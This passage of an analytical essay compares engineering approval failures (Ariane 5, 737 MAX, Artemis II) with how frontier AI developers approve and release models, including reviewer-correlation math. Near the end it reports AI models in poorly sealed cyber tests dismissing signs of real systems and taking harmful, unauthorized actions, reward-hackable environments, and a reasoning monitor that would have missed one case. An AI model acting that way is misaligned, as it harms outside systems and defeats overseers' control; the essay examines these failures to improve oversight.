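The FAA's rules required the analysis to cover human error, but the agency did not notice that it fell short when it issued the permit or when it renewed it. In July 2013, the FAA waived the requirement, although Scaled had not asked for a waiver. It cited other safety measures as justification but did not make sure that Scaled was following them or determine whether they would prevent a catastrophic pilot error.

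The FAA could have learned more about the vehicle. Some of its technical staff told the safety board that their managers had filtered out questions for Scaled that did not directly concern public safety. The staff also faced pressure to finish each permit review within 120 days, and the agency had not clearly distinguished public safety from mission safety. With SpaceShipTwo, as with Starliner, a narrow definition of safety discouraged the authorizing body's engineers from asking about parts of the design that mattered.

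Full certification might not have prevented the accident, because a certifying body could have relied on the same hazard analysis and shared Scaled's assumption that trained test pilots would operate the feather correctly. The FAA's authorization did not fail by the standard of the agency's legal duty, since the wreckage injured nobody on the ground, but the pilots had to rely on Scaled for their own protection.

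## When the system in use is no longer the system that was approved

Starliner's thrusters ran hotter in flight than their qualification limits, but they were still qualified on paper. If someone changes a system's configuration or uses the system outside its operating limits, part of the evidence behind the design approval no longer applies, and the approval lapses in substance. The certificate looks the same, so people who rely on it may not know that anything is wrong.

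The usual defense is change control. Engineers record each change, work out which of the original tests and analyses it affects, and redo those before the changed system goes into service. This works only if they know what the original approval assumed, and many of those assumptions are never written down.

### Ariane 5: proven software on a new trajectory

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4.

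The software ran in two identical units that measured the rocket's movements, one active and one on standby. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a limited range, and on Ariane 5 the number was too large for that format. The specification required a unit's computer to shut down after any such error, so the standby unit stopped, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then processed the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

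Engineers had looked for this kind of error years before. They found seven variables that could cause it but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the other three within range. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and an outside reviewer would have struggled to find the assumption among so many documents.

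The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5. It belonged to a function that aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for a short time after liftoff so that a late hold in the countdown would not require 45 minutes or more of realignment. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but the project kept the function, presumably because leaving working software alone seemed more cautious than changing it.

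The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The supplier tested the units rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never under the rocket's flight conditions. The project also simulated the whole rocket, but with software stand-ins in place of the units. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

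The officials who authorized the launch could hardly have caught the problem. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found nothing in the launch preparations or the countdown that contributed to the failure, and the rocket would have passed a check against its approved design. To see the danger, the officials would have had to compare the trajectory with the units' operating limits, which the specification did not state. The board wanted a statement of such limits to be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

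### The Boeing 737 MAX: an outdated description

Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4, unchanged, on a different flight trajectory. Boeing changed the software on the 737 MAX, but the officials who set pilot training were still working from a description of the old version.

The Federal Aviation Administration approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added a flight control function called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS originally operated only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and increased the amount it could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed a condition based on g-force, so one faulty sensor could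 now activate MCAS.

One group of FAA staff judged whether the 737 MAX met airworthiness standards. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed to move to it from an older 737. The group's decision set a condition for operating the aircraft. Boeing wanted the group to require only a short computer-based course, because simulator training would have been slower and more expensive for airlines. The group believed that MCAS worked only at high speed, so it left the system out of its 2017 training report. Airlines' pilot manuals did not explain it either.

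In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the change by November 2016 and had deceived the group about it. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider role of MCAS, but the office deciding on training did not have that information. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification in 2019 also found that the FAA had learned about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

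Faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. An accurate description would probably have led the group to ask for more training, but training might not have been enough, since Boeing and the FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault before the second crash. MCAS's dependence on one sensor was a design flaw, and the 2016 change warranted a new review of both the design and the training.

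### Artemis II: keeping the heat shield and changing the flight

NASA's Artemis II mission, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, is a contrasting case. NASA knew the heat shield on its Orion capsule had a flaw, but it kept the shield and changed the conditions the shield would face.

The flaw had appeared on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022. Orion's heat shield is made of Avcoat blocks, a material meant to char and wear away in a controlled way during re-entry. On Artemis I, chunks broke off instead. Cabin temperatures stayed normal, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe.

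Orion had returned by a "skip" entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, climbs out and comes down again. NASA found that gas kept forming inside the Avcoat between the two dips, while the lower heating slowed the growth of the porous char that normally lets gas escape. Pressure built up until the material cracked. NASA had simulated the skip on the ground before the flight, but with much more intense heating than Orion experienced, so porous char formed as expected and the problem did not appear. A test at extreme conditions therefore does not automatically cover milder ones.

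The design had also changed more than its history suggested. *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft* (Wattles, 2026) reports that NASA chose Avcoat partly because the Apollo capsules had used it. Apollo's shields, like the one on Orion's first test flight in 2014, held the material in a honeycomb. NASA then switched to blocks, which were easier to make, and Artemis I was the first real flight of that design. About 6 percent of the Artemis I shield happened to be permeable to gas, and those areas did not crack. The Artemis II shield had no permeable areas, though it was nearly identical to the Artemis I shield in the properties engineers were tracking. The manufacturing change that removed the permeable areas came before Artemis I flew, when nobody knew that a lack of permeability could cause cracking.

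NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reported that engineers were considering both a modified heat shield and a different path home. The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* reported that technicians had installed the Artemis II shield before Artemis I flew, and that replacing it would have delayed the launch further. NASA also argued that a new manufacturing process would introduce new uncertainties. The agency chose a steeper, shorter entry with a small "loft" instead of the full skip. An independent review team agreed with NASA about the cause of the damage.

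Some specialists thought NASA should not put a crew on board. Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, objected to the computer tool NASA used to predict cracking. He told Wattles that it estimated when cracks would start but not how they would grow, and that their growth could destroy the shield. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut and a member of the review team, accepted that limitation. But the tool had reproduced the cracking on Artemis I and matched laboratory tests, and a three-hour meeting at NASA headquarters in January 2026 removed his doubts about flying. He still called it "a deviant heat shield" and expected it to crack. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation and did not fear for the crew, rated the risk as moderate, not low.

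Artemis II splashed down safely on April 10. Engineers counted nine spots where char had broken off, compared with 103 on Artemis I (EconoTimes, 2026; Lausson, 2026). In October, NASA (2026) announced that detailed analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected.

The count is better evidence for NASA's account of the cause than the safe landing is. NASA had predicted less damage on the new path, and there was less, even though the shield's material was, if anything, more likely to crack. The result does not answer Camarda's question about how a large crack would grow, because the new path avoided the conditions for large cracks. Camarda had expected a safe return. Before re-entry, he told Wattles in *Heading home* that he was more worried that success would convince NASA's leaders that their way of making decisions was sound.

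NASA handled the flaw in Orion's heat shield differently from the shuttle's foam. It found the cause before flying again and wrote a modified return path into the flight plan, so the design approval and the authorization referred to the same known defect. NASA plans to use that path only for Artemis II and to give later capsules more permeable shields. Those flights will combine a new material with a different return path, so NASA will need new evidence for them.

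### Why AI approvals lapse faster

Changing an aircraft or a rocket usually takes months and produces drawings, but an AI developer can replace a model's weights or standing instructions overnight and keep the product's name. Developers have released updates and withdrawn them within days. Customers also add their own instructions and tools, and users bring tasks that neither the developer nor the customer anticipated.

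Suppose a hospital approves an AI system to draft discharge letters. The developer updates the model in March. In April, the hospital's IT department connects the system to patients' prescriptions so that the letters will be accurate, and by May doctors are asking it to check doses. Each group had a sensible reason for its change, but the system now gives clinical advice, and the hospital approved it only to draft letters.

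AI also makes it harder to limit a review to what has changed. NASA recertifies only the affected parts of a spacecraft, because engineers can usually trace which parts a new valve or seat affects. But retraining a model can alter its behavior in areas unrelated to the purpose of the training, and nobody can yet reliably list which of the old test results still hold. Reviews are easier to limit when the change is to tools or access rights. If a customer gives a model a web browser, for example, a reviewer can at least concentrate on what a browser makes possible.

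New uses can also bring out abilities that nobody has tested. The Ariane units had one function that the rocket did not need, and the inquiry board recommended that no software function run in flight unless necessary. A general-purpose model has many abilities that a given job does not need. Developers can train it to refuse some requests, but they cannot cleanly remove an ability they have not noticed. The nearest equivalent to the board's advice is to withhold tools and access that the job does not require.

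Developers can even lose track of what has gone into their own models. Anthropic trains its models partly in practice environments, where they earn rewards for completing tasks. By spring 2026, the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before being used again. This process resembled change control in aviation, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

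### Tests that were not sealed off

Anthropic's testing incidents, mentioned in the first section, show how an approval can fail even when nobody has changed anything. The models were attempting simulated cyberattacks without their usual safeguards, which Anthropic said was acceptable only if the test environment contained them. Everyone assumed it did, but it had an open internet connection.

Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July and reported a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The fourth took place in January, so the false assumption had gone unnoticed for about six months. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more incidents and found none of similar severity.

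The September assessment also revised Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company had described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had reason to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It now concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. In the most serious case, researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

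Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which makes them failures of operational authorization. But the open connection also exposed a second failure, a flaw in the models that was more severe than the company's pre-release tests had shown. Those tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. In a later simulation of this situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. These figures are hard to apply to the real world because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

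A separate incident suggests that a bad connection was not the whole problem. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 still took unauthorized actions when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

Someone has to check operating conditions directly instead of accepting a description of them. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behavior, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A test of the network connection would not have depended on that reasoning. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have a model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision, before the real test. It also asks them to tell models not to use the internet, instead of telling them they have no access to it. That instruction still applies if the connection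 turns out to be open.

### What should trigger a new decision

After a change, the design approval holds if the existing evidence still covers the system and how people are using it. If it doesn't, the approving body has to decide again. The authorizing body has to decide again more often, as the table shows for AI systems.

| What happens | New design approval? | New authorization? |
|---|---|---|
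| The developer retrains or replaces the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Someone removes or weakens a safeguard | Yes, unless the approval already covers that version | Yes |
| Someone adds a tool or access right that the approval does not cover | Yes, for whatever the addition makes possible | Yes |
| A customer starts a new use within the operating limits | No | Yes |
| A customer wants a use outside the limits | Yes | Yes |
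| Actual conditions turn out to differ from the assumed ones | Yes, if the evidence does not cover the actual conditions | Yes, and operation stops until then |
| The system shows an anomaly | Yes, if the anomaly contradicts the approved analysis | Yes, before operation resumes |
| The approving body narrows the limits to avoid a known flaw | Yes, to confirm that the flaw is tolerable within them | Yes |

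Under these rules, Ariane 5's trajectory would have required a new design approval for the units even though nobody had changed them. The change to MCAS would have required both design approval and operational authorization, with both groups at the FAA receiving the same description of it. Artemis II belongs in the last row.

Reviewers should compare each new version with the approved one, not the previous one, because twenty small updates can add up to a different system even if none of them looks important on its own. Space shuttle managers made the mistake of comparing each damaged O-ring with the last one.

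Someone also has to decide whether a change is big enough to require a new approval. US aviation rules treat a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. A similar definition for AI would have to refer to behavior, which is harder to measure than weight. Letting the person who wants the change classify it alone is a poor choice. NASA's technical authorities can force a recertification, and an AI developer could give its safety staff the same power.

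One objection to requiring full approval for every change is that models change too often. For AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration addresses this by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each one must pass. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a program that reads X-rays, where a fixed set of images can show whether an update has made it worse, but it suits a general-purpose model less well because the tests can cover only the behavior that somebody thought to test.

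Urgent repairs are a harder case. If attackers have found a way around a safeguard, waiting weeks for approval of a fix could do more harm than the fix itself. The developer could install the fix immediately under a temporary authorization that expires unless the approving body confirms the change within a few days. Meanwhile, the developer could restrict the system's access, as NASA restricted Orion's flight path, or switch off the affected function.

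## When a second decision-maker catches more errors and when fewer

A second body improves safety only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. In the Challenger and Ariane 5 failures, the extra layers shared the weakness of the ones they were supposed to back up. Challenger's last flight went through four levels of approval, and Ariane 5's standby unit shut down for the same reason as the active one.

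### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration only, that a careful reviewer misses 10 percent of serious flaws, and that a second reviewer is just as good. If either can stop the system and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of serious flaws will get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

Reviewers who read the same evidence tend to miss the same flaws. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely their misses coincide, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. If each reviewer misses a share p of the flaws, both miss a share p² + ρp(1−p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. When one reviewer misses a flaw, the other then misses it 55 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if their misses were independent.

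Dividing the work can also leave some flaws that neither reviewer is responsible for catching. If g is the share of such flaws, the pair misses g + (1−g) × 5.5 percent. A gap of about 4.8 percent brings the miss rate back to 10 percent and cancels the benefit of the second reviewer. One such gap appeared when Starliner was already in orbit and NASA and Boeing still had to work out who had authority over key safety decisions.

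Finally, each reviewer may be less careful because the other one exists. If each now misses 20 percent of errors, the pair misses 12 percent, which is more than one careful person would miss alone. The harm is this large only because the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 4 percent.

| Illustration | Each reviewer misses | The flaws that get through |
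|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers | 10% | 1% |
| Two correlated reviewers (ρ = 0.5) | 10% | 5.5% |
| The same two, with 4.8% of flaws in neither remit | 10% of the flaws in their remit | 10% |
| Two correlated reviewers who relax | 20% | 12% |

These figures depend on each reviewer being able to stop the system alone. If two independent reviewers both had to agree to stop it, they would let 19 percent of the flaws through. The figures also apply only to flaws that both bodies can see. An approving body cannot know that a particular test machine will have an open internet connection next month, so the authorizing body is the only check on that flaw and misses it 10 percent of the time.

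A second reviewer also blocks more safe systems. If two independent reviewers each wrongly block 5 percent of safe systems, together they block 9.75 percent (1 − 0.95²). If 1,000 systems come up for a decision and 50 have a serious flaw, adding the second reviewer stops 4.5 more flawed systems on average and wrongly blocks 45 more safe ones, or about ten for each extra catch. That ratio stays the same when the reviewers' errors are correlated, provided the correlation affects both kinds of error equally. At ρ = 0.5, for example, the extra catches and the extra wrongly blocked systems both fall by half. But the second body's salaries stay the same, so each flaw it catches costs more.

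### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Some engineers had proposed that separate teams write the same program, so that a computer could run all the versions and take the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later studied NASA's technical authority.)

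Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have been expected on only about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

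Some programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently at the same rates, they would probably have shared no failures. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59. But they are the most closely matched pair from different universities, and many pairs had no failures in common.

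Students can make the same mistakes without copying each other. For example, the programs had to recognize when three points lay on a straight line, which can happen in two ways, and more than one student checked for only one of them. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, flaws that survive design approval will tend to be ones other reviewers would also miss.

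The experiment covered one small program written mostly by inexperienced programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI agents instead of students. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million further tests, against 115 expected, and the same geometric mistake appeared across different agents and programming languages. Redundancy still helped on average, since grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut mean failures from 387 to 131. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members failed on the same inputs.

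If both bodies use AI models to read transcripts and grade tests, correlation between the models' errors will affect oversight. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If those figures carried over to missed flaws, which is a big assumption, two AI reviewers in the worked example would both miss 7.9 percent of flaws, and two human reviewers between 1.9 and 3.7 percent. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

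The rule for combining judgments also affects how many errors reviewers catch. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A majority vote overrules a reviewer who is alone in spotting an error. If any reviewer can stop the system, that error is caught, but the system also stops for every reviewer's false alarms.

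### When people relax because somebody else is checking

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. Others received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected, with the defects correctly marked. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of them and missed 16 percent, while people checking after the robot found 3.3 and missed 34 percent.

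That roughly matches the doubling in the worked example. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board, so the people working with the robot were probably looking less attentively. Counting the hours a reviewer spent or the pages they read would not have revealed the difference.

People seem less likely to slacken if they can't see the earlier result. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked volunteers to search simulated mammograms for rare targets. Some worked in "blinded" pairs, whose members knew that someone else was inspecting the same images but couldn't see what the other had found. They searched as hard as people working alone. One person found 40 percent of the targets and each pair found 71 percent, slightly more than expected from two independent inspectors. The pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms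 as one person.

In a second experiment, the later inspector saw marks from an apparently reliable partner. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while those who went first spent 8.9. But people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly more than the later inspectors, and the pairs still found far more targets than individuals.

Some earlier studies that Cymek reviews are less encouraging. People doing several tasks at once checked substantially less when they could see a reliable partner's results. In one study of a simulated chemical plant, two people monitoring the automation side by side did no more cross-checking in total than one person alone. Studies of radiologists double-reading real mammograms have produced conflicting results on whether the practice finds more cancers.

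An official with a favorable safety report from the developer, a heavy workload and a launch deadline would be working in the conditions that made people relax. But the effect may differ in size, because volunteers who search images for an hour have much less at stake than someone who must sign a launch decision.

### Sagan's warning about redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), about proposals to add guards at US nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long extracts. Sagan described two ways, besides shirking, that extra protection can reduce safety.

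One risk of redundancy is that an added component can cause all the others to fail. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. An extra guard could secretly work for the attackers. If an outside body keeps its own copy of a frontier AI model's weights, thieves have another place to steal them from.

A second safeguard can also cause overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected. Using Challenger as his example, Sagan argued that Thiokol's managers withdrew their objection to the launch after a Marshall official reminded them of the backup O-ring, although the cold could stiffen both rings. One manager later recalled concluding that "the secondary O-ring would seat." Overcompensation probably explains part of their reasoning, alongside the pressure from Marshall.

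An AI developer could react to an outside check in the same way. In the worked example with ρ = 0.5, the second reviewer's benefit disappears if the developer relies on that reviewer and so submits systems with 1.8 times as many serious flaws.

Sagan showed that these effects are possible but not that they are large. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that no public data existed on their strength. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn found that if each new guard instead lowered everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, total protection rose far above Sagan's peak and never collapsed.

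In Sagan's numbers, a second guard raises protection from 60 percent to 84 percent if the two act independently, and protection starts to decline only when a third is added. Shirking is therefore a better argument against a long chain of approvals than against having two bodies.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) later simulated all three effects. Adding guards backfired because of infiltrators, and shirking made matters worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. The simulation assumed Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow from them but doesn't test whether they are true.

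### Making a second judgment of an AI system more independent

Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. Jones (2025) points out in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper on hardware, that no amount of redundancy can reduce the failure rate below the rate of failures with a shared cause. Engineers reduce those failures by using different technologies and manufacturers and by keeping the components apart. For AI review, the closest equivalents are separate tests, separate access to the model and separate funding.

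An authorizing body that reruns the developer's tests will mostly reproduce the developer's results. It needs its own tests, which the developer has not seen and so cannot have trained the model to pass. If the developer mainly tested short conversations, for example, the authorizing body could give the model long tasks with working tools.

If both bodies use AI to write or grade tests, they should choose models from different developers. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27 percent of the improvement that would have occurred if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models raised this to 44 percent, while varying the instructions made little difference. Failures overlapped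 most on extreme inputs, where a second opinion would be especially useful.

Separate access means the authorizing body can run the exact configuration it is judging, including internal versions with weaker safeguards, and read the raw transcripts. If it sees only the developer's summary, it cannot catch what the summary leaves out, however independent its staff are. The shuttle's top-level reviewers had this problem in 1985, when their briefing left out the effect of cold.

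An authorizing body that sees the developer's verdict early could catch fewer errors. Following Cymek's blinded design, it could first review the operating limits and the raw data, record its own judgment, and only then read the developer's conclusions.

Funding the two decision-makers separately removes one shared reason to approve a system, but others may remain. For example, a government that pays for its own reviewers may still want a domestic company to release its model first. Even with separate funding, reviewers who trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers may overlook the same danger. Hiring some reviewers from other fields, such as hospital safety or fraud investigation, would help.

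Nobody knows the miss rates or the correlation for real reviewers of AI systems, but an overseer could measure them by giving both bodies copies of a model with deliberately planted flaws and recording which ones each body finds. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans so that screeners see threats more often. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test would probably underestimate the miss rates. But if the authorizing body found almost nothing that the approving body had missed, it would need different tests, better access or different people.

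## How AI developers approve a model and decide to release it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish rules for deciding when a frontier model is too dangerous to use or release. The rules cover the most severe harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and sabotage by the models. At all three companies, employees test the model, other employees judge the results, and executives or an internal committee decide. Outside groups also test some models, and governments have begun to ask companies to delay releases, but neither has a vote under the companies' rules.

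### Who decides

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical threshold could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

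OpenAI's staff test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the results. The group can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then considers this guidance and makes the final decision. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and makes that person responsible for accepting residual risk. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had OpenAI confirm the committee's power when the company restructured in October 2025.

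OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under Californian and European rules, but it still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are independent of Anthropic's management and investors and own no shares in the company, according to its July 2026 announcement that Ben Bernanke had joined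 them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptably low. Once a model reaches a listed level of dangerous capability, a company committee must find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version named three councils that might review the company's response, but it joined their names with "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which would decide.

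| Company | Design approval | Authorization of internal deployment | Authorization of release | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The advisory group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | No separate sign-off, though some capability levels require safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule them |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in one situation, the board and the trust too | An internal review beforehand; the policy itself mainly requires an account afterwards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, by implication |
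| Google DeepMind | A company committee | The same review, but only for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research skills | A company committee | Nobody named |

At OpenAI, one executive can make all four decisions. Anthropic requires two people, but the same two make every decision, and the policy does not cover what happens if they disagree. Google DeepMind's committee judges the safety case and approves the release in a single step.

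None of the three companies lets its safety reviewers block a release. OpenAI's advisory group is in roughly the same position as NASA's chief engineer and safety chief in 2006, who could record their objections to a shuttle launch but could not stop it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Executives still judged the evidence, but going ahead without safeguards would have meant breaking a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea recalls that the first goal was to create "forcing functions",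 which would make companies work urgently on protection because they could not proceed without it.

Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have all shown strong safety measures that it has yet to match. "Highly capable" means able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically. In any other situation, the company decides whether to pause.

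The new policy also introduced the only requirement for approval from people outside management. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Requiring their approval is sensible because the argument would let a company release a model it considers dangerous. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so management has a large say in whether its decision needs that approval.

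In April, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and required that they approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). In July, it narrowed access to the completely unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. As a result, fewer people can notice if a report has left something out.

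### The gate for internal deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different safeguards for three stages. Researchers first keep a new model in sealed test environments. When staff begin to use it, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. OpenAI adds protections against public misuse when it releases the model externally. These stages roughly correspond to testing, internal operation and public operation, but the safeguards change between them without any change in who makes the decisions.

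The Preparedness Framework is weaker on internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, concludes that High cyber capability probably triggers safeguards against misaligned behavior when OpenAI deploys a model widely inside the company, but that High capability for AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. If that reading is right, a model that excels at AI research, which OpenAI would want to use mainly in-house, needs security against theft but no special safeguards against misaligned behavior.

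Anthropic checks models before staff use them. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a "pre-internal-deployment review process". However, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy mostly regulates what it must report later. Once Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It can leave its account of how it decided to deploy the model until the next regular report. Each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and reports can be six months apart, so the account could appear about seven months after staff started using the model.

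A requirement to check each group of users separately might have prevented a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the same Risk Report. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic had approved its models for public use with such classifiers in place, but that approval did not cover the different configuration the contractors were using.

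An unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing, and the company then tightened its test environments, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. An expense that large gives a company a reason to reduce monitoring, and outsiders would not easily notice if it did.

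In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

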